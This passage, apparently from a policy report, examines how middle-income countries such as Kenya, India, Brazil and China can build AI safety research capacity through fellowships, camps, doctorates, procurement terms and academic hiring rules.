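A more serious problem with using wages or taxes to slow dangerous AI is that it could make models less safe. Developers use human feedback partly to make models refuse harmful requests. If feedback becomes more expensive, a company might delay its model, as intended in the paper, or it might buy less feedback and release a less safe model. The paper assumes that companies would not want to release severely misaligned models. Better pay for data workers is easy to defend on other grounds, but it could raise or lower catastrophic risk.

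The premise about fine-tuning has held up best. Developers still publish the weights of strong models, and fine-tuning them takes modest hardware. One technique the paper describes cut the memory needed to fine-tune a model with 65 billion parameters from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, which fits on a single processor. The Kharagpur work suggests that India has people with the skills to weaken a model's safeguards. This is stronger evidence of a misuse risk than of the paper's main concern, a highly capable system that pursues its own goals. Almost every country faces the same misuse risk, so it gives India a reason to act but no special influence.

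Procurement has had less attention but may offer more dependable leverage. None of the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied documented access to an unreleased model or to the internal workings of a closed one. A ministry buying a chatbot for millions of patients could make such access a condition of the contract. Legal researchers could find out which terms sellers accept, such as a right to test each update, permission to publish the results and a duty to report errors. Large buyers like India or Brazil would probably get better terms than Kenya could alone.

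### Why countries with little leverage might still care

If most middle-income countries have little control over frontier AI, the reason to study its severe risks has to be their exposure to them. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues make that case in their 2024 paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people. They give six reasons why the countries they call the "Global South", which for them excludes China and Singapore, should pay attention:

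- Rich countries may automate the office and factory work that they now send abroad, which would remove the advantage of cheap labour.
- Autonomous weapons and cyberattacks may make armed conflicts more frequent and deadly in regions that already have many of them.
- Governments with weak courts and a history of repression may use AI to watch and silence opponents.
- People may be easier for AI to manipulate where trust in technology is high and schooling is limited.
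- Models that absorb Western norms from their training may push other cultures further to the margins.
- A system whose goals conflict with human welfare may cause mass death, possibly even human extinction.

The first of these reasons is stronger than the fourth, because a country like India can count the jobs that depend on foreign clients and track what happens to them. The fourth relies on surveys of trust and studies of misinformation, and it isn't obvious that AI can more easily manipulate people who generally trust it.

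Only the sixth reason depends on humans losing control of AI. The other five describe harms that people could cause with systems that follow instructions, and several of these harms have already begun on a smaller scale. This narrows the dispute over scope, since an economist who studies call-centre jobs today is also collecting the baseline needed to measure the effect of much stronger systems.

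The 2024 paper also argues that domestic rules won't be enough, since users can get around national blocks and the data centres running a model may be abroad. It recommends that states form coalitions and that there be expert groups dedicated to highly capable AI. Even a small country could start cheaply with an expert group, provided it had members who could follow the technical evidence.

### Local questions or central ones

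Specialising in local questions makes sense because local researchers have knowledge others lack. A team in Nairobi can tell that a Swahili phrase is too harsh, and a hospital in São Paulo can observe how its staff use a diagnostic tool. Such work is often cheap and can also be useful elsewhere. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that criminals in any country can exploit a model's weakness in one language by translating their requests into it.

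The main objection is that specialists in local matters may end up supplying material for other people's research. Adan and colleagues examined who controlled the design, computing power, data, funding and access to models in each of the twelve African projects they studied. Projects that African researchers designed but that depended on outsiders for the other resources were rated partly independent at best. Only two projects were rated highly independent: one on speech recognition by Sunbird AI in Uganda, and SAfriSenti, a South African project on detecting sentiment in text. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

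Kenya's part in the joint exercises illustrates the concern. In the first, its institute graded and analysed Swahili responses. In the second, it also wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation, but the lead institutes ran the models and scored the results with their own tools. Poverty can't be the whole explanation, since there is no record of Canada's institute running models in these exercises either. Controlling a study need not cost much. Sunbird's main experiment took about 20 hours of processor time, and SAfriSenti had no outside funding.

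Research on a local subject isn't always done by local researchers either. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested models in 12 Indic languages for *IndicSafe* and found that safety judgements on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. Both work for Oracle in the United States. Their results may help people in India but add little to the capacity of Indian universities.

The objection is strongest for questions that have no local version, such as how to detect a model that hides its abilities or how to supervise a system that outperforms its supervisors. If middle-income countries leave these questions entirely to others, they will have to take the answers on trust. But some local questions also bear on central ones. Studying why a model refuses a request in English but grants it in Yoruba can help show how far safety training extends beyond the examples it used, which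 matters for every frontier model.

A country with few specialists, such as Kenya, would do better to choose a local question that requires its researchers to run models and study their internals than one that needs only translation and grading. It could also keep one or two people working on frontier risks so that ministers have someone to ask. India has enough researchers to work on both local and central questions, and China already publishes so much safety research that it doesn't need to choose between them.

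## Training researchers through short programmes and doctorates

Someone has to train researchers before Kenya can keep even one or two working on frontier risks. Field-building, which means deliberately creating a research community where none exists, usually starts with short programmes. A charity can run a week-long camp without a professor or an accredited degree. A doctorate usually takes four years or more, but it produces people who can supervise future doctoral students.

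### Student camps in Brazil and South Africa

Condor Camp is a residential programme for Brazilian university students. It first covered existential risks in general, meaning dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and later concentrated on AI safety. The Brazilian university FGV sent seven students to one of the AI safety editions, and two people from earlier camps returned for that edition as mentor and facilitator. Participants attend lectures on technical research and governance, do exercises with the speakers, give short talks to each other and plan a project or a career move.

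The organisers published their results in a funding application on Manifund, a crowdfunding site. They had surveyed students from the second camp after twelve months and from the third after six, and 70% replied. According to the application, 4% were working in AI safety positions, 23% had done some safety research and 32% had shifted towards a career in the field. Two students wrote a handbook on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network works internally, and got a class on the subject started at FGV in Rio de Janeiro. The class may matter more than the outcomes measured in the survey, since it can reach students who never went to a camp.

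People whose careers changed were probably more likely to answer the survey. If the 32% describes only those who replied, and nobody else changed direction, the true figure is about 22%. In the latest camp, 82% of participants thought they would have been unlikely to achieve similar results without it. That is encouraging, but people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done, especially when organisers they like are asking.

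In November 2024 the same team held a week-long camp in South Africa for 24 participants. The team recruited from leading universities there and elsewhere in Africa, and planned to favour students new to AI safety. The results are also published on Manifund. Eight participants applied for entry-level programmes; all eight passed the first screening, and two got further. Six were building up local AI safety activity, including the first student groups on the subject at the University of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch University. Two worked on evaluations for Britain's AI Security Institute through a group in Cape Town.

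The organisers also asked participants, before and after the camp, what stood in the way of a career in AI safety. The number who named a lack of knowledge fell from 15 to 8, while the number who named a lack of funding rose from 5 to 10. A week of teaching can fill some gaps in students' knowledge, but it also shows them how few paid positions there are.

Other student events have been smaller still. *Unlocking Careers in AI Safety through Event Methodology* describes a December 2023 event that its organisers call Brazil's first AI alignment hackathon. Teams worked on a problem for a few days, and the paper reports three noteworthy submissions. One stated aim was to find members for a student group at the University of São Paulo. Such an event can find interested people but can't train them very far.

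### Mentored research in Cape Town and Nairobi

The Cape Town group, now called AI Safety South Africa, began by running two introductory courses on AI safety, each with more than 100 participants. According to its 2025 application on Manifund, its director helped at least ten people decide to move into the field. They include an engineer at BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses from London, and people who have published papers at two large AI conferences.

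From January to April 2026 the group ran a much more selective three-month research fellowship on cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work with each other and with people, and how groups of AI systems can go wrong. More than 1,000 people applied. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports an acceptance rate of about one in 100 and a final group of ten fellows. They came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland.

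Each fellow worked on a research question with a mentor. One designed a benchmark to test whether AI agents can tell when it is appropriate to pass on private information. Two others built a tool to explore whether agents can draw out people's views and represent them faithfully in a group discussion. The programme shows that researchers in poorer countries can work on central questions like these, not only on local ones.

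All eight mentors the Cooperative AI Foundation names work outside Africa, at places such as Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The group in Cape Town organised the fellowship and provided the office and research managers, one of whom was a doctoral student at the University of Cape Town. Using mentors from abroad is a sensible way to start, and video calls make it cheap. But unless some fellows become mentors themselves, the fellowship can grow only as fast as it can recruit mentors abroad.

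The ILINA Program, in Kenya, selects recent African graduates for a junior research fellowship. Cecil Abungu, whose papers on developing countries' leverage over AI were discussed earlier, applied for its funding. Fellows take a seminar and then do a mentored research project. The program's *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* covers the main laws, standards and company commitments of the previous two or three years, and then briefly introduces social science research. This introduction is useful for law graduates, who may never have designed a study. The 2026 fellowship had governance and technical tracks, according to *Junior Research Fellowship*, a listing for applicants.

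The ILINA Program's research topics seem to have moved closer to the decisions African governments make. The governance topics in its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* included preventing large biological attacks and persuading governments in the Global South to worry more about existential risk. The later *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* includes African policymaking as one of seven areas and suggests turning evaluation results and data on AI's effects in African countries into recommendations. A ministry is more likely to find such recommendations useful than a general argument for worrying about existential risk.

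At Brookings' February 2025 webinar *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*, the ILINA scholar Grace Chege presented a study of open models as a route to safety research in Africa. Chege argued that such models help outsiders check AI systems, but that African researchers still depend on what foreign companies choose to release and often lack computing power, electricity and funding. In its funding request on Manifund, ILINA claims a "creditable record" of placing people in leading fellowships and governance organisations, but it gives no numbers, so outsiders cannot compare its record with Condor Camp's.

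A three-month fellowship can also build on a doctorate. Research ICT Africa's *RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows* (2026) describes four places for researchers who have or are working towards a doctorate at a university in Southern Africa. Fellows help develop the organisation's framework for studying AI and justice, and write scholarly and policy papers. Three months is long enough for a trained researcher to finish a paper in a new field, though it is a short time to learn how to do research.

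### Courses for officials

AI Safety Asia, a non-profit founded in 2024, trains both researchers and people who will use research. Its pilot, AISA Scholars, was a 12-week fellowship for junior researchers and government staff, starting with the Philippines and Indonesia, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Governance Academy* (2025). Both countries are middle-income. Teaching researchers and officials together should help the researchers learn what officials can act on, and give officials someone to call when they don't understand a vendor's claim.

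In a session for parliamentarians, AI Safety Asia also aimed to explain how language models work, compare approaches to regulation and have participants try a "jailbreak", an attempt to bypass a model's safeguards through prompts. A member of parliament who has bypassed a chatbot's safeguards in ten minutes will probably ask the company selling it better questions, even without being able to judge a technical evaluation.

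The need for such courses is fairly clear, but their effect is much less so. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), which drew on six roundtables, lists limited capacity, poor data and weak cybersecurity among the problems Southeast Asian governments share. In a press release, AI Safety Asia (2026) reported having "engaged" more than 2,000 AI governance professionals in 16 Asian countries. Someone can count as engaged after attending one meeting, so the figure shows the size of a network rather than the number of people trained.

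In Kenya, CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, runs an AI policy fellowship for policymakers and regulators. A second group has completed it (CIPIT, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Fellowship Wrap up Ceremony*, 2026). A university has an advantage over a visiting charity because its lecturers will still be in the same city when the officials need help with drafting. Another project, COMPASS, has sought money on Manifund for a fellowship open only to serving civil servants in poorer countries, arguing that they can influence policy from the first day.

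To test these courses fairly, an organiser could count how many officials had, a year later, put a testing requirement into a contract, asked a local researcher for advice or objected to a vendor's claim. It could then do the same for officials who had applied but not got a place.

### The warnings of 2023

Condor Camp began when funding was easy to get. Until November 2022, funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good, were willing to pay for experiments in countries with no AI safety community. Many organisers presented AI as one of several threats to future generations, which was an awkward argument to make where so many people were already poor.

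The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the movement lost one of its largest sources of money. Other funders became slower and more cautious. Several projects in poorer countries stopped. Some of their organisers had families to help support and couldn't wait, so they had left by the time grants returned. Professors and other experts in Brazil, India and Mexico reportedly told students that AI safety was like a doomsday cult and not rigorous.

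A third phase began in March 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. ChatGPT had already made AI a common topic of conversation. Organisers in Brazil found people much more willing to discuss extreme risks and even to change careers. These three phases describe Brazil and similar places with young, donor-funded groups. They fit China poorly because its universities were already publishing hundreds of AI safety articles a year.

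One Condor Camp organiser warned at the time that the new enthusiasm carried risks. Inexperienced groups might rush to lobby ministers, do it badly and leave officials unwilling to listen to anyone else on the subject. Training might draw talented people into AI who then built more capable systems, and there were anecdotes of people doing this after emigrating for a safety fellowship. The most gifted students might also have found international opportunities anyway, in which case a programme would get credit for careers it hadn't changed. The organiser advised teaching a small group first, asking experienced people for criticism early and approaching senior officials only after building a record.

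The programmes have grown since then. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, supported Condor Camp in June 2023 and gave it $652,465 for its 2024 programme. AI Safety South Africa moved from introductory courses to supervised research, roughly the order the advice recommended. In February 2026 it and ILINA were among the hosts of a session at the India AI Impact Summit. The Tech Governance Project's *Toward Collective Action* listed Kenya's special envoy on technology among the speakers. Groups that were teaching students a few years ago now have access to senior officials, so the quality of their advice matters more.

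It is still hard to tell how much the other two warnings apply. Condor Camp's published results count people who moved into safety work but not people who went to build AI products. The worry about students who would have succeeded anyway is greatest for the most selective programmes. According to Manifund, applicants to the Cape Town fellowship included people who had published at leading conferences and people from Oxford and Stanford. A programme that takes one applicant in 100 from such a pool will tend to choose people with other offers.

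The organisers could measure the fellowship's effect at little cost. More than 1,000 people applied for ten places, so some of those rejected must have been almost as good as those accepted. Asking both groups two years later what they were working on, and comparing their answers, would give a far better estimate of the effect than the fellows' own opinions. The South African camp takes another approach by preferring newcomers, accepting students with weaker records in return for a better chance of changing what they do.

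### From admission to a first post

A computer science graduate in Nairobi might want to know whether safety fixes that a developer makes in English also work in Swahili, and who is liable when they don't. A short fellowship could produce a pilot study, but to answer the question properly the graduate would need several years, access to real requests from patients or customers, and enough knowledge of the law to understand what the results mean.

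Admission is the first obstacle to a doctorate. In Kenya and South Africa, applicants normally need a master's degree. The University of Cape Town (UCT) plans fewer research places at each successive level in its African hub on AI safety. The UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists 15 planned places at honours level (a one-year degree after the bachelor's), four at master's level and one for a doctorate. If one of the four master's students leaves for a software job, the hub loses a quarter of the potential candidates for its doctoral place.

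The student then needs a supervisor, and preferably two for this question: a computer scientist to judge whether the tests are sound, and a lawyer to judge whether the argument about liability would hold up in court. Few universities in any country have both a computer scientist and a lawyer interested in AI safety. Those that do must still decide which department registers the student and which supervisor gets the credit, or one supervisor will lose interest.

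Indian, Brazilian and Chinese doctorates usually include taught courses, so a computer science student could take one in the law faculty. A South African doctorate normally consists of a thesis alone, so a student there has to learn the second discipline informally or sit in on classes meant for other students. UCT plans an interdisciplinary honours course on AI safety and a more technical one in the mathematics department, which would let students learn some of this before the doctorate.

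A student who needs data must get ethical approval and an agreement with whoever holds the records, and either can take most of a year. Computing may be less of an obstacle if the student uses open-weight models, though a long series of experiments needs reliable access. It makes sense to apply for the data in the first months, before the research question is final. Many students settle the question first and then spend their third year waiting for the data.

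The thesis then goes to examiners, usually including some from outside the university. If the thesis is interdisciplinary, an examiner from computer science may find the experiments too simple, and one from law may find the legal chapters too thin. The supervisors can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance what counts as a contribution and by having the student publish chapters as separate papers, each reviewed by people in its own discipline.

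After that the graduate needs a job, ideally one that uses both halves of the training.

### Four ways to organise a doctorate

Students can also complete an entire doctorate in their home country. India's Prime Minister's Research Fellowship, for example, supports doctoral students at leading Indian institutes for up to five years. Domestic doctorates give local academics practice in supervising, but the country must already have someone able to supervise the topic.

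Doctorates can take a long time to complete. Studies of South African students who began their doctorates in the 2000s found that roughly half had graduated after seven years. Many studied part-time while working, so the figure reflects students' need to earn a living as much as the quality of their supervision.

CAPES, Brazil's federal agency for graduate education, pays for "sandwich" doctorates, a compromise between studying at home and studying abroad. The student enrols at a Brazilian university, spends some months at a foreign one and returns to finish. The China Scholarship Council pays for similar visits. Students can learn a method that nobody at home teaches while staying enrolled at their home university, which awards the degree. A visit works best when the student arrives with data and a clear question. Completion rates among these students are bound to look good, because the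 agencies choose people who have already got through the early stages, when many others drop out.

A regional consortium shares supervisors and teaching among universities that couldn't each support a programme alone. The best-known African example is the Consortium for Advanced Research Training in Africa (CARTA), which the African Population and Health Research Center in Nairobi and the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg jointly lead. CARTA works in public and population health. Its fellows, mostly junior staff at member universities, register for a doctorate at one of those universities and attend joint seminars timed to the stages of a thesis, from the proposal to the final draft.

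CARTA has admitted more than 200 fellows, and more than half have graduated. The final share will be higher, since the later groups have had less time to finish. The consortium's most useful feature for a new field may be that its fellows already have university jobs. Their employers release them to study and expect them back, so they don't need to find a first post after graduating. An AI safety consortium could copy this, but it would find it harder to recruit supervisors, because Africa had many more experienced health researchers when CARTA began than it has AI safety researchers now.

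A student who does the whole doctorate abroad gets access to the strongest laboratories immediately, and the home country needs no supervisors. The Council of Graduate Schools, an association of North American universities, followed students who began American doctorates in the 1990s and found that about 57% had finished after ten years. The rate was 67% for international students and 54% for Americans. This doesn't prove that going abroad helps people to finish, because American universities pick foreign applicants from a very large pool, and a foreign student who drops out may lose the right to stay in the country. The home country gains nothing from the degree unless the graduate returns or keeps working with people there, and its own academics get no experience of supervising.

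For China, a domestic doctorate is the obvious choice in most areas of AI safety, and India can offer one in some areas. Brazil has large graduate schools but few specialists, so a domestic doctorate with a period abroad suits its students. For Kenya, and for smaller countries with one or two possible supervisors, a consortium looks like the best option, with some students going abroad for topics that nobody in the region can supervise.

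### Where doctoral students can go

Doctoral places in AI safety are hard to count in these countries because students usually enrol in an ordinary department and choose a topic later. The single place on UCT's list is unusual in being labelled AI safety. Students elsewhere at UCT may be doing related work, and the UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* refers to training for more than 20 researchers from at least seven countries, though that covers much more than doctorates.

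China has by far the most supervisors. Tsinghua University's large output of safety articles must have come from more than a handful of people, and Peking University has a well-known alignment group. In India, the Kharagpur group that studied mixed-language requests and the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras are natural places to apply. In Brazil, the visible activity comes before the doctorate, in the interpretability class for FGV undergraduates and the student group in São Paulo. A Brazilian doctoral student would probably have to persuade a supervisor in machine learning or law to take on a safety topic.

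Outside funding can help a student do that. The Cooperative AI Foundation offers fellowships to doctoral students working on cooperative AI, and one of its fellows is the UCT student who helped manage the Cape Town programme. The foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications, 35% more than in 2025. Interest is growing quickly, but this doesn't increase the number of supervisors.

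### How quickly supervisors can multiply

Growth in the number of doctoral supervisors depends heavily on how many graduates stay in the country. Suppose a country has ten supervisors of AI safety doctorates, each with three students. If 70% of the 30 students finish within five years, and a quarter of those 21 graduates stay and become supervisors, the country gains 5.25 supervisors on average. If 10% of the original supervisors retire or leave in the same period, it ends the five years with 10 + 5.25 − 1 = 14.25 supervisors.

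In general, if each supervisor has *s* students, a share *c* of them finish, a share *r* of the graduates become supervisors at home and a share *d* of existing supervisors leave, then the number of supervisors grows over each five-year period by the factor

1 + *s* × *c* × *r* − *d*

With the numbers above, the factor is 1.425, so the number of supervisors doubles in a little under ten years. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

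| Assumption | Supervisors after five years | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 70% finish, 25% of graduates stay, 10% of supervisors leave | 14.25 | 10 |
| Only 50% of students finish | 12.75 | 14 |
| 20% of supervisors leave | 13.25 | 12 |
| Only 10% of graduates stay as supervisors | 11.1 | 33 |

Raising the share of graduates who stay from 10% to 25% takes more than twenty years off the time needed for the number of supervisors to double. If the share falls below about 5%, the number of supervisors shrinks, however good the training is. A government that pays for more doctoral places without creating posts for the graduates could spend a great deal and have hardly any more supervisors a decade later. Graduates who leave can still benefit a regulator or hospital that hires them, but they don't add to the supply of researchers.

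The calculation is optimistic in at least two ways. It assumes that 70% of students finish within five years, which is better than the South African and American figures. It also assumes that graduates start supervising students straight away, when most need a few years of research first. If they wait five years, doubling takes about 13 years instead of ten.

In a small country, results can also differ widely from the average by chance. Two supervisors with six students might produce four graduates. If each graduate has a 25% chance of staying, the chance that none stays is about 32%. The country would then have at most two supervisors after five years of work, as it did at the start. A consortium spreads that risk, because a university that loses its only specialist can borrow one from a neighbour.

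### Whether five years is too long

A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will probably finish in 2031 or 2032, and AI changes much faster than that. A thesis built on the ten-megawatt threshold that Abungu and colleagues proposed in 2023 would have been out of date before the examiners read it. AI agents also now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and finish many research tasks that would take a skilled person several hours. By 2032 they may do most of what a doctoral student spends the first two years learning to do.

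This is a strong argument against some doctorates. A thesis that measures how often today's models give unsafe answers in Hindi will be out of date by the time it is finished. The same argument counts strongly against making a ministry wait for doctoral graduates when it has to decide on a chatbot contract next year.

This objection is weaker against a thesis about a method or an institution. A student who works out how to tell whether a model refused a request in Yoruba for safety reasons or failed to understand it can apply the test to each new model. One who spends five years observing how nurses respond to an AI system's advice will have records that nobody can recreate later, even with better software. Much of the time in such studies goes to negotiating with hospitals, recruiting patients and waiting for outcomes, which faster coding does little to shorten.

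Automated research could help poorer universities, since a student in Nairobi can now run experiments that used to need a team of engineers. But a department still needs people who can tell whether the results are right, which is harder when an agent has written the code. A country without such people would have to trust the companies that built the agent. Agents may also take over the junior work through which researchers have traditionally learned to judge results. Supervisors may then have to teach this skill more directly, for example by having students find the errors in an agent's study before they run one of their own.

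A country can also get supervisors sooner by retraining academics it already has. A professor of public health or administrative law knows how to design a study and supervise a thesis, and might need six months or a year to learn enough about AI to co-supervise with a computer scientist. In the calculation above, retraining one academic a year would add five supervisors in five years, almost as many as the 30 doctoral students would. Together, the two groups would raise the number of supervisors from ten to about 19. Research ICT Africa's fellowship for people with doctorates resembles this approach, though three months may be too short, and professors with full teaching loads would need their universities to release them.

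## Academic posts across disciplines and the loss of researchers abroad

A graduate whose thesis combines computer science and law may struggle to get a lecturer's job in either subject. Universities usually create posts within departments, and departments want people who can teach their courses. The computer science department may doubt that the graduate can teach operating systems, and the law department may want someone to take over contract law. If neither hires the graduate, he or she will probably join a software company or leave the country. Either way, the universities lose a future supervisor, and the number of supervisors grows quickly only if a fair share of graduates find academic posts at home.

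### Who counts as qualified in India

The University Grants Commission (UGC), which regulates most Indian universities, sets minimum qualifications for academic staff. Applicants for an assistant professorship may hold a master's degree in the advertised subject or in a relevant or allied subject. The Uttarakhand High Court confirmed this in July 2026, according to Luthra's *Master's Degree In Allied Subject Valid For Assistant Professor Appointment* (2026).

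Recruiters can change which subjects they accept as allied. Nearly fifty people went to the Allahabad High Court over the recruitment of assistant professors in Uttar Pradesh. Agrawal (2026), in *Courts Can't Expand Academic Eligibility For Assistant Professor Post*, reports the court's ruling that a recruiter's past acceptance of a subject as allied gives candidates no lasting right to have it accepted again. A graduate in technology policy could therefore qualify for a political science post in one hiring round and not in the next.

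A few days later, the same court decided a case about Lucknow University. It held that specific qualifications for business administration teachers in a university's own statutes override the general criteria, according to Agrawal's *Specific UGC Qualifications For Business Administration Faculty Override General Eligibility Criteria* (2026). The judges quashed the chancellor's order cancelling the appointments of two associate professors, the Hindi news site Pardaphash (2026) reports. Business administration combines economics, law, accounting and psychology. A university that wants to hire in AI governance could likewise list in its statutes the combinations of degrees it accepts. Changing a statute is slow, but applicants would then know whether they qualified.

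The draft regulations in UGC (2025) propose a simpler test, which would let people teach the subject of their doctorate even if their earlier degrees were in something else. Candidates for assistant professorships could also qualify through the subject of their national eligibility test for lecturers. India's Ministry of Education presented this as flexibility. A law graduate with a doctorate in computer science, for example, could teach computer science. But the change would help less if someone's doctorate combined law and computer science, because students normally register for a doctorate in one subject.

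Teachers objected that the draft would weaken academic rigour and give selection committees too much power through subjective criteria, according to Careers360's *What the new UGC regulations on recruitment mean for academics*. That discretion could help or hurt an interdisciplinary applicant. The draft puts three external experts on each committee, all senior professors in the subject. For a computer science post, these will be computer scientists, who may not know how to assess the applicant's work on liability.

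### What Indian universities count

The draft also sets minimum requirements for senior hires. An associate professor needs eight years' experience and eight publications, and a professor needs ten years and ten publications. These can be peer-reviewed journal articles, book chapters or patents, or a smaller number of books. Conference papers aren't listed, although much of the best AI research appears at conferences. A committee might accept them as book chapters if the organisers publish the proceedings as a book, but an applicant can't count on that.

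A professor must also have supervised one successful doctoral student alone or two jointly, so joint supervision earns half the credit. The student with the Swahili chatbot needed both a computer scientist and a lawyer, and each supervisor would need a second joint student to meet the requirement. UGC could fix this cheaply by giving full credit to two supervisors from different disciplines.

Candidates must also show notable contributions in four of nine areas, including teaching in Indian languages, online courses, start-ups and research funding. Advising government isn't one of the nine, so an academic who spent a year helping a ministry write its chatbot contracts would have to present the work as consultancy or community service.

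Until February 2025, UGC also kept an approved list of journals. Some institutions recognised only publications in those journals when they hired, promoted or funded staff, according to Times Higher Education's *End to approved journal list ‘blow’ to Indian research quality*. UGC dropped the list after complaints about centralisation and about predatory journals, which take fees and publish almost anything. Each university now sets its own standard. UGC republished the 1,474 titles in *Suggestive Parameters for choosing Peer-Reviewed Journals* (2025) for reference only, saying that inclusion implied no endorsement. Universities can now recognise the venues where their AI safety researchers publish, though cautious ones can keep using the old list out of habit.

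Following directions from the Bombay High Court, India's University Grants Commission told universities and colleges to fill their empty teaching posts and report on recruitment by 3 December 2026, according to Kashmir Life's *UGC Directs Universities, Colleges to Fill Vacant Faculty Posts*. Universities in a hurry will probably replace each person with someone similar, since the posts already belong to departments. A vice-chancellor who wanted to hire in AI safety would first have to persuade a department to redefine its vacancy.

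### Brazil's interdisciplinary committee

CAPES, the Brazilian agency that pays for doctoral visits abroad, also evaluates the country's graduate programmes. It sorts them into subject areas, and a committee of academics judges the programmes in each area. Without a suitable committee, a programme that combined computing and law would, like an interdisciplinary thesis, be judged by academics who each know only half of it.

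CAPES set up a multidisciplinary area in 1999 and renamed it "interdisciplinary" in 2008. It is now Area 45, with its own coordinator and separate deputies for academic and professional programmes, according to CAPES's *Documento de Área Interdisciplinar* (2026). CAPES had approved a cumulative total of 19 courses in the area by 2001 and 595 by 2018, and its *Relatório do Seminário de Meio Termo* (2019) describes the area as the only one with programmes in every Brazilian state. The number of programmes CAPES evaluated in the area at the end of the 2013–2016 cycle was lower, at 329, partly because it had moved some fields into new areas and because one programme can offer both a master's and a doctorate.

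According to CAPES (2016), the growth likely occurred because the area encouraged universities to propose courses in new fields and accepted proposals from young or remote universities that were still building their graduate schools. A small university with three computer scientists and two lawyers can't support a doctorate in either subject but may manage a joint one. Accepting such proposals may also have hurt the area's reputation. Thürler (2025) argues against seeing interdisciplinary work as academic leftovers, but warns that programmes need coherent lines of research and can't accept every topic.

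The committee can help an AI safety programme get recognition, but it doesn't hire lecturers. Public universities in Brazil fill permanent posts through public competitions, and each announcement names a field and usually the degrees that applicants need. A graduate whose training was split between two subjects still has to win a competition in one of them. A law professor can teach in an interdisciplinary programme while holding a post in the law faculty. That arrangement fits the area's purpose, which according to CAPES (2022) is to work where disciplines meet and not to replace them.

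CAPES has also changed how it judges articles. It used to grade journals in a list called Qualis, which it published for the last time in January 2026, according to *The New Scientific Production Assessment Procedures Implemented by CAPES*. For 2025–2028, committees can use three procedures, which CAPES (2025) sets out:

- They can grade an article from A1 to A8 by its journal's citation record, with credit for good national journals.
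- They can use the same scale but add evidence about the article itself, such as its citations.
- For a programme's selected best work, they can read the article and judge its conceptual advance, relevance and impact.

An article in Portuguese on who is liable when a Brazilian hospital's AI system fails may collect few citations and still change how judges decide such cases. A committee that read the article would see that value, which citation counts probably wouldn't show. But reading takes time, so committees read only selected work and will still grade most articles by metrics.

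### China's interdisciplinary degrees

At the end of 2020, China's government added a fourteenth category, "interdisciplinary", to its official list of degree categories. Its first two subjects were integrated circuits and national security studies, and intelligence science and technology joined in 2022. The list matters in practice because Chinese universities need authorisation to award degrees in a subject, and they plan student places and staff around the subjects they have. A researcher whose work fits an official subject is easier to appoint than one whose work falls between two.

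None of these three subjects is designed to combine computer science with law. Technical safety research can fit within intelligence science, and some governance research can fit within national security studies, though it would probably focus more on threats to the state than on harm to individuals, such as a chatbot misleading a patient. China has made some new combinations of fields as secure as old disciplines, but the government chooses which ones. Brazil's system leaves more of that choice to universities.

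### What interdisciplinary work does to a career

The best-known evidence on careers comes from the United States. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko's *Prominent but Less Productive* (2015) covers 854 scientists with doctorates at 52 university-industry research centres and about 32,000 of their articles. *Administrative Science Quarterly* published the final version in 2017.

To measure how interdisciplinary an article was, they looked at the subjects of the works it cited, using this formula:

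interdisciplinarity = 1 − Σ *s*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ

The sum runs over every pair of subjects *i* and *j*, including each subject paired with itself. The shares of the article's references in the two subjects are *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ, and *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of the subjects, measured by how often other articles cite them together. Combining distant subjects raises the score more than combining close ones. If half of an article's references are in computer science and half in law, with a similarity of 0.1 between the two, the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.1), or 0.45. If the second subject were statistics, with a similarity of 0.6 to computer science, the score would be 0.2.

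Scientists whose work scored 0.1 higher published about 7.7% fewer papers over their careers, after allowing for factors such as age, field and university rank. Their papers got about 6.9% more citations on average. A difference of 0.1 is roughly the gap between the average article in the sample (0.62) and the average article in *Nature* or *Science* (0.71).

These two effects nearly cancel in total citations, since 0.923 × 1.069 is about 0.99. So the candidate will look weaker to a committee that counts papers, but almost no different to one that counts total citations. Leahey and colleagues also describe interdisciplinary work as high-risk, which matters to a young researcher who needs a permanent post before the citations accumulate.

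The career-long figure may overstate how much interdisciplinary work reduces output, because people who choose such work may differ from those who don't. To account for this, Leahey and colleagues compared each scientist's more interdisciplinary years with the same person's other years. Scientists still published fewer papers in their more interdisciplinary years, but the coefficient was much smaller, implying about 1.4% fewer papers in a year for each 0.1 increase in interdisciplinarity. Because one figure covers a whole career and the other a single year, the true effect of choosing this work could lie between them.

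Most of the delay in interdisciplinary research seems to come before an article reaches a journal. Leahey (2017), in *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity*, attributes it mainly to planning, coordinating and doing the research rather than to hostile reviewers. If that is right, changing which journals a university counts when it assesses researchers won't solve the whole problem, but giving people from different departments time to work together can help.

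These results may not apply to India or Brazil, and there is little comparable evidence from middle-income countries. Everyone in the sample worked in the United States, had published something and belonged to a research centre, so the sample excluded people who had already given up. Most were engineers or natural scientists. The count covered only articles in Web of Science journals and left out book chapters, which matter a good deal in law.

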